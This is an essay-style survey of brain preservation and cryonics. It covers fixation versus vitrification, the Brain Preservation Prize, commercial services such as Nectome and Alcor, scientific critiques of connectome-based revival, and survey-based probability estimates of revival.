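Shawn Mikula, Fahy's early rival for the prize, embedded fixed mouse brains in plastic, which required 268 hours of soaking. De Wolf calculated that the same process would take six years for a human brain. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse brain, so it is about 14 times as wide, and soaking time rises with the square of the distance the chemical must travel, which gives 14 × 14 × 268 hours. The plastic would probably harden before it reached the centre.

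### Fixing the brain before cooling it

The winning method came from Aurelia Song, a recent MIT graduate who published at the time under an earlier name. She joined 21st Century Medicine and combined fixation with vitrification in a procedure called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Fahy had considered fixing brains first but lacked the money, and the foundation helped fund the work.

Song pumped glutaraldehyde through an animal's blood vessels, which stopped decay and bonded the brain's proteins together. This kept the brain stable for the hours she needed to introduce the cryoprotectant slowly. Going slowly did not prevent shrinkage on its own, so she also had to find a way to get the cryoprotectant across the blood-brain barrier. Once it had spread through the brain, she could vitrify the tissue at −135 °C. She recalls in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*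 (2026) that she spent nine months perfecting the method on rabbits and one day adapting it to pigs.

Hayworth watched Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm a rabbit and a pig over three days, and kept tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he was not observing them. He then imaged samples from randomly chosen parts of each brain and judged them with Seung. The foundation announced the small-mammal prize of $26,735 in February 2016. According to the announcement, printed in Cryonics magazine (2016), the rabbit's circuits looked identical to those in brains that had only been fixed. Mikula's mouse brain came close to winning, but Hayworth found damage at its core. Song's pig brain won the large-mammal prize in March 2018.

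These awards are the best evidence that a whole mammal brain can be stored long-term with its connectome intact. Nobody could image a whole brain at the resolution needed, so the judges examined samples, but these were chosen at random, so widespread damage is unlikely to have been missed. The main limitation was that Song started with healthy, anaesthetised animals whose hearts were still beating, which is very different from how Suozzi died. The awards also could not show that a preserved connectome is enough to bring back a person. In Conscious Entities' *Brain Preservation Prize* (2018), an adviser to the foundation called the result remarkable but doubted that such research would ever lead to personal survival.

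### Why fixation divides the two movements

Chemical fixation suits someone who hopes to be scanned, because the tissue never has to work again. But it is a serious obstacle to repairing the brain in place, because Merkle's repair machines would also have to undo the chemical bonds that fixation creates throughout the brain.

Alcor welcomed the 2016 prize but declined to adopt the method. Its president, Max More, wrote that fixation was toxic, "wreaking havoc on a molecular scale", and much harder to reverse than vitrification alone. He called fixation a dead end for research into reversible preservation. He also warned that it makes freezing damage worse where too little cryoprotectant gets in, which is common in real cases. He noted that Song had advised cryonicists not to adopt her method yet.

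Aschwin de Wolf had already argued that vitrification leaves more options open than chemical fixation, because future doctors could scan a vitrified brain or chemically fix it later, but could not easily reverse fixation. He also thought that advocates of fixation made their case harder by linking it to uploading, since supporters then had to accept two controversial ideas instead of one.

The argument about options is good if both methods preserve the structure equally well. But if shrinkage or ice has destroyed the connections, a vitrified brain may have no options left. More replied that shrinkage only makes connections hard to see and does not show that they are damaged. That is true, but the same difficulty meant that Alcor could not show they were intact.

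Not everyone who wants the original tissue restored agrees with Alcor. Fight Aging!'s *Alcor Position Statement on Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2016) holds that a copy is not the self, but is undecided about fixation. It argues that restoring any preserved brain would require such advanced technology that undoing the fixation might not add much to the difficulty.

Like Alcor, Hayworth was reluctant to see cryonics organisations use the new method, but for a different reason. In *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, he gave a "steadfast NO" when asked whether they should start offering it immediately. He pointed out that they had sold another procedure for years without meeting even his minimal expectations for showing that it preserved the brain's circuitry. His foundation wants researchers to publish their results for the wider medical community to review before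 anyone offers a service. This position was still on its website in 2025 (Brain Preservation Foundation (2025)).

De Wolf had objected to a similar demand in 2013. He argued that cryonics relies on future medicine, so nobody can prove today that it works, and dying patients have to act on incomplete evidence. This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on seeing a revived patient first, but it does not address Hayworth's demand for evidence that researchers could already get with a microscope.

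### New results without fixation

In 2026 Fahy's team published their most detailed evidence for vitrification alone, in the preprint *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They vitrified and rewarmed rabbit brains and found no visible ice damage, though the tissue had shrunk enough to obscure its structure. When they partly washed out the cryoprotectant before examining the brains, the tissue expanded and neurons and synapses became recognisable again. Washing out more of the cryoprotectant damaged the neurons.

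The team also examined small samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and cryoprotectant perfusion began three hours after his death. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples still had visible synapses and mostly intact cells under an electron microscope.

*Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a blog post by a writer who favours fixation, called the paper a clear step forward but noted that it did not show that the connectome could be traced. The team examined its re-expanded human samples only under a light microscope, which cannot show whether the finest connections survived. The results make it less likely that shrinkage destroys everything it hides, but they do not yet match what Hayworth and Seung saw in the fixed brains.

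There is stronger evidence that vitrified tissue can work again. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that were stored for up to a week at −150 °C or below. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Their synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength associated with learning.

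The team then tried whole mouse brains. When they gradually raised the cryoprotectant concentration, the brains shrank to less than half their normal mass and no synapse responded. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a weaker solution limited the shrinkage, and about one attempt in three produced testable tissue. Slices from those brains also showed long-term potentiation.

This is the kind of functional test that Aschwin de Wolf wanted, and it shows that vitrification need not kill brain tissue. The whole-brain results support Hayworth's view that success with slices does not guarantee success with a whole brain. German and colleagues warn that the work has limited relevance to cryonics, because their mice did not go through the changes that occur around a patient's death. The researchers tested tissue for hours after rewarming and did not revive an animal.

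### What patients can now buy

Song left 21st Century Medicine and founded Nectome to develop her method for people. She first planned to use it on terminally ill customers while they were alive and under anaesthesia, and the procedure would have killed them. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reported that the company had taken deposits, including one from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, although the service was not yet on sale.

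The law did not allow this, so Song spent years adapting the method for use after death. She had hoped for a window of about two hours after death. She tested the method on the brain of a 46-year-old man who had donated his body, starting about 90 minutes after he died. She considers it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that nobody could trace the connections even in the better parts. Experiments on rats led her to shorten the window to 12 minutes.

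Nectome's current procedure therefore depends on medical aid in dying, in which a terminally ill person swallows a lethal drug prescribed by a doctor. The team has to wait for the declaration of death and then begin almost at once. Song has completed the necessary surgery on pigs in four and a half minutes, and the resulting images appeared traceable. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched her preserve a rat after a five-minute delay. He chose slices of its brain at random, had an outside laboratory image them and consulted several neuroscientists before concluding that the connections were traceable. He then recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome. His check was careful but covered only one rat, and nobody has yet published comparable images from a human brain preserved within the limit.

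By early 2026 Nectome was selling the service in Oregon and Washington, where assisted dying is legal. It would not have suited someone who died as Suozzi did, with more than an hour between her last breath and the first chest compressions. Her case also shows how little control a patient has over timing when death comes naturally, even in a hospice chosen because it was close to Alcor.

Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit organisation in Oregon, uses fixation without requiring a scheduled death. Its *Services* page lists the procedure at $45,000, or $36,000 for long-term members, including sending technicians to the patient anywhere in the continental United States. That is much cheaper than neuropreservation at Alcor, but Song's results suggest that many patients whom technicians reach after death will have serious gaps in fixation.

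Vitrification without fixation remains the standard approach at Alcor and at Tomorrow.bio, a Berlin company that mainly serves European customers. The two camps also work together. Tomorrow.bio's founder, Emil Kendziorra, wrote a research plan with specialists in both vitrification and fixation (McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*). Sparks also stores some patients in liquid nitrogen when it cannot carry out fixation. De Wolf argued for such a fallback in 2013, pointing out that chemicals need open blood vessels to spread through a brain, while cold can reach tissue in any condition.

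## Hendricks's charge of false hope and the rationalist case for signing up

Michael Hendricks published "The False Science of Cryonics" in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2015, the same month as Harmon's article about Suozzi. He studies the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* at McGill University. He doubted that an upload would be the same person, but his main objection was that a map of a brain's connections could not restore anyone's mind.

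Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* reprints the core of Hendricks's argument. Biologists have known the complete wiring of the worm's 302 neurons for 30 years, yet they cannot simulate the worm from it. A wiring diagram shows that two neurons meet, but little about what one does to the other. That depends on the exact molecular make-up of the synapse, which contains thousands of proteins. He thinks memories consist of details at this level. Cryonics organisations do not preserve those details, he wrote, and nobody could read them out if they did. He concluded that revival was "an abjectly false hope" and that people who profit from it deserve anger and contempt.

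### Whether a connectome is enough

Hayworth replied that the worm is hard to simulate because biologists know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse behave. Researchers could learn this from experiments on other worms and then apply it to the map of a particular one. Textbooks already describe the main types of synapse in the retina, for example, so he thought a map alone would show whether a given retinal cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its field of view. He added that electron microscope images also give evidence of a synapse's strength. He expected neuroscientists to know enough by 2100 or 2200.

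Hayworth then asked whether someone with complete general knowledge of the species could tell from one worm's connectome that it had learned to avoid a smell. Hendricks replied in the comments with a taste experiment by Ohno and colleagues, in which worms learned when one form of the insulin receptor moved to particular synapses. As far as Hendricks knew, there was no evidence that the wiring or the shape of the synapses had changed, although nobody had checked with an electron microscope. He thought memories probably take many physical forms.

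Aurelia Song, who developed the fixation method that later won the Brain Preservation Prize, suggested in the same thread that the two men meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a diagram in which each neuron is a point and each connection a line. Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed electron microscope images, including each neuron's type and therefore much of the chemistry of its synapses. Song agreed that the diagram was not enough to simulate a worm. She asked Hendricks which detail would be missing from both the images and general knowledge of the species, but he did not reply in the thread.

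His receptor example is a possible answer. If receptors can move without changing how a synapse looks, electron microscope images would not show the memory. But fixation bonds proteins in place, so the memory could still be in the tissue, and a future scan might detect the receptors directly. The example therefore counts more against reading memories with today's microscopes than against preserving them.

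Neuroscientists are divided on how much detail matters. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The paper describes one reason for caution about maps of synapses. When researchers chill mature hippocampal tissue, its dendritic spines (the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit) disappear, and they return in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something other than the visible spines must record where they belong.

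Wiring maps have now been tested in the fruit fly as well as the worm. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used electron microscope images of preserved slices to model the fruit fly brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the model partly reproduced the fly's natural feeding behaviour. This supports Hayworth's claim that a map combined with general knowledge can predict what a brain does. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, so the model does not show that a map records what one animal has learned.

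Hayworth runs Aspirational Neuroscience, a group trying to settle this question. Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* describes the group's $100,000 prize for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The neuroscientists who answered the survey in late 2024 expected slow progress. Their median forecast was a 50% chance of fully emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

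### Whether preservation keeps the molecular detail

Aschwin de Wolf replied for Alcor that Hendricks had confused cryonics with uploading. In Alcor's *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading*, he explained that the organisation's default plan is to repair the original brain, which does not require simulating it. This is a fair answer to the worm example but not to the point about molecular detail, because a repaired brain needs its memories just as much as an emulation does. On that point, Alcor said it knew of no rigorous study showing that its procedures irreversibly destroy the information that makes someone who they are.

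Four academics, including David Crippen of the University of Pittsburgh and Natasha Vita-More of the University of Advancing Technology, gave a stronger answer in *MIT Technology Review* that October. *Cryonics* magazine (2016) reprinted their article. They accepted that a mind is more than its connections, but argued that people can preserve something without understanding it. Laboratories routinely freeze and revive cells and embryos, although nobody fully understands how any cell works. Below about −120 °C, molecular activity slows by more than 13 orders of magnitude, whichever molecules the mind depends on.

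Their best evidence came from the animal Hendricks studies. One of the four had trained *C. elegans* worms to remember an odour, then frozen and revived them. The worms still behaved as they had learned to, so the molecular details that held the memory had survived. This is good evidence that extreme cold does not necessarily erase memories, but much weaker evidence about patients, because the worms were alive when they went into storage and small enough to revive afterwards.

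### The objection to selling it

In his reply to Hayworth, Hendricks granted that simulating a worm is possible in principle and said he did not object to research on preserving brains. He objected to charging people for a service that relies on technology nobody has. He compared it to a colony on Mars, which he thought sounded amazing to work on, though he had no respect for anyone selling tickets there in 2015. He did not think Suozzi had been especially credulous, but he worried that companies could exploit people making decisions at the end of their lives.

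Hayworth agreed that nobody should sell an unproven procedure. He thought such sales made it impossible for mainstream scientists to discuss the subject civilly. He called Alcor "a small, highly-suspect company" and wanted only regulated doctors to preserve people. But he wanted the law to let terminal patients like Suozzi begin preservation before their hearts stopped, so that they would not have to starve themselves first.

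Fight Aging! defended Alcor as open about its methods and their limitations, and argued that cryonics will improve only if people practise it. Alcor said in its own defence that it is a non-profit and that most people pay through affordable life insurance. That answers the accusation of profiteering, but not the complaint that customers are buying something untested.

### Signing up without proof

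Many people in the rationalist community regard cryonics as a reasonable gamble even though nobody can show that it works. In Cryonics magazine, de Wolf noted that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both arranged to be preserved and argued publicly for cryonics. Neither regards the copy problem as a reason to refuse cryonics.

De Wolf did not regard signing up as a good test of rationality, since most intelligent people have not done it. He thought signing up also took a strong desire to live, optimism, a willingness to stand out and, above all, the ability to cope with the unknown. In his experience, many sceptics turn out to be afraid of waking in a distant future without the people and things that gave their lives meaning.

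The lack of detailed criticism also influenced some rationalists. In *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics* (2010), Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who blogged as ciphergoth, begged experts to explain why cryonics would fail. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology had barred cryonicists from membership and called the prospects of reviving a frozen human "infinitesimally low", but Crowley found that it gave no supporting detail. He wrote to the critics he could find. Michael Shermer, a sceptic, recommended three authors, all of whom considered cryonics technically plausible. John Bischof replied that the distinction was between tissue that was alive when frozen and tissue that was dead, and that nothing he could write would make this clearer.

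Crowley thought this distinction was far from obvious to people who think of the brain as something like a computer. Engineers can sometimes recover overwritten data from a hard drive, and the computer scientist Ed Felten had frozen memory chips, removed them from a machine and read their contents. Crowley accepted that neuroscientists could refute cryonics by working out how memory is stored and showing that freezing always destroys it.

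In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle describes a similar experience with Hendricks. He asked Hendricks for references several times, and Hendricks eventually sent a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation, which had just awarded a prize for a method developed by cryobiologists sympathetic to cryonics. Merkle concluded that no published article gives a technical reason why cryonics would fail, and that the simplest explanation for this is that cryonics works when done under reasonable conditions.

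That conclusion does not follow. A reader of Crowley's blog had already suggested another explanation for the silence. Scientists attack homeopathy because patients may choose it over treatment that would save them, whereas cryonics patients are already beyond medical help. A critic could spare them only expense and false hope, which gives scientists little reason to spend months on a refutation. Hendricks's receptor example was also the kind of specific technical point Crowley had asked for, though it did not show that preservation destroys memories.

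Other commenters objected more directly. David Gerard compared cryonics to grinding up a CD and charging customers to store the pieces until someone could reassemble the music. Bram Cohen, the inventor of BitTorrent, thought a ground-up CD might well be recoverable because its format includes error-correcting codes. Brains have redundancy but no such codes, so he expected any damage to lose some information. Crowley agreed that some loss was certain and said it should be compared with what living people lose naturally.

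Cohen also doubted that revival would be worth having. He imagined waking as a slightly damaged emulation, kept as a pet by beings far more intelligent than himself, long after everyone he knew had died.

### Working out the odds

Someone who accepts that cryonics might work still needs to know how likely it is. Andrew McKenzie (2024), in *How likely is brain preservation to work*, an essay on LessWrong, breaks the question into six steps:

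1. Preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for the person to survive.
2. The person's own preservation is close enough to the ideal.
3. The brain remains safely in storage.
4. Civilisation survives for long enough.
5. Somebody develops a way to revive people.
6. Somebody uses it to revive this person.

McKenzie gives a figure only for the information kept under ideal conditions. He suggests 41 per cent, the median answer from the neuroscientist survey, although his own estimate is higher. The other percentages in this table are illustrative.

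| Ideal preservation keeps the information | Person's own preservation is good enough | Each of the other four steps | Chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 80% | 80% | 13% |
| 41% | 20% | 80% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 3.3% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 41% | 50% | 50% | 1.3% |

Alcor charges $80,000 for neuropreservation, which works out to about $600,000 per expected revival if the chance of revival is 13 per cent, or about $6 million if it is 1.3 per cent. Whether either price is worth paying depends on how much someone values the life they might get, so Cohen's worry about the future matters here.

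Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. McKenzie warns against treating the steps as independent. If preservation does keep the information, he expects supporting evidence to accumulate, preservation organisations to grow stronger and more people to work on revival. Someone who would give each later step 50 per cent on its own might give it 80 per cent if the information survives, which raises the overall probability from 1.3 to 13 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable for the development of revival technology, but successful preservation hardly affects whether civilisation survives.

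McKenzie thinks the biggest problem is how well each person is preserved. Some people die alone and nobody finds them for days, medical examiners cut up brains, and delays stop the chemicals from spreading. Lowering the chance of good preservation from 80 to 20 per cent cuts the chance of revival from 13 to 3.4 per cent.

Much higher estimates usually assume that several of these steps succeed. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance at 85 per cent or more, but only if the person is well preserved, the future is not dystopian, and nanotechnology and revival technology develop roughly as Merkle expects. Someone deciding whether to sign up cannot assume that any of these conditions will be met.

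### What neuroscientists and physicians think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked only whether a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would retain enough information to decode "at least some long-term memories", which is much less than a whole person. The median of 41 per cent also obscures a split, since the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory gave a median of 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the other neuroscientists, but this difference was not statistically significant.

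Another survey question was closer to what a patient would need. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved animal brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. This rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells. Many respondents evidently agreed with Hendricks that structure alone may not be enough. McKenzie thinks they are wrong, because memories can survive cardiac arrest and could not do so if they depended on ongoing activity.

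Only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the others responded to the survey. The invitation did not mention brain preservation, so enthusiasts for the idea are less likely to have dominated the sample. A LessWrong post, *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, presented the results as very important news for anyone who had not signed up because they thought success extremely unlikely. That is fair for people who doubted that preservation could work under ideal conditions, but the results are no reason to be more optimistic about real patients preserved after a delay.

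In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They asked the physicians to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. The median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that such a brain kept a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. The question assumes an excellent preservation and leaves out everything that has to happen afterwards, so the estimate is not the chance that a patient will be revived. Replacing the 41 per cent in the first row of the table with 25.5 per cent lowers the result from 13 to about 8 per cent.

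When the researchers asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9 per cent of the physicians called it plausible and 47.0 per cent implausible. More of them supported helping patients who wanted preservation, and 70.7 per cent would allow doctors to prescribe an anticoagulant to a dying patient to improve it. For patients using assisted dying, 44.3 per cent supported starting preservation after they lost consciousness but before their hearts stopped, and 28.8 per cent opposed this.

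All three researchers have a stake in the subject. Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow.bio, McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, which offers the procedure, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. CryoDAO, a research association with Kendziorra on its board, funded the neuroscientist survey. The researchers published unfavourable answers as well as favourable ones, so there is little reason to distrust the figures themselves.

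In the 2026 paper they compare the physicians' 25.5 per cent with the 22.0 per cent rate of survival to hospital admission after resuscitation for cardiac arrest outside hospital. They acknowledge that the two figures involve different kinds of uncertainty, but the comparison still makes cryonics look more promising than it should. The resuscitation figure counts patients who survived, while the physicians were guessing whether an ideally preserved brain would still contain the information needed to attempt a revival.
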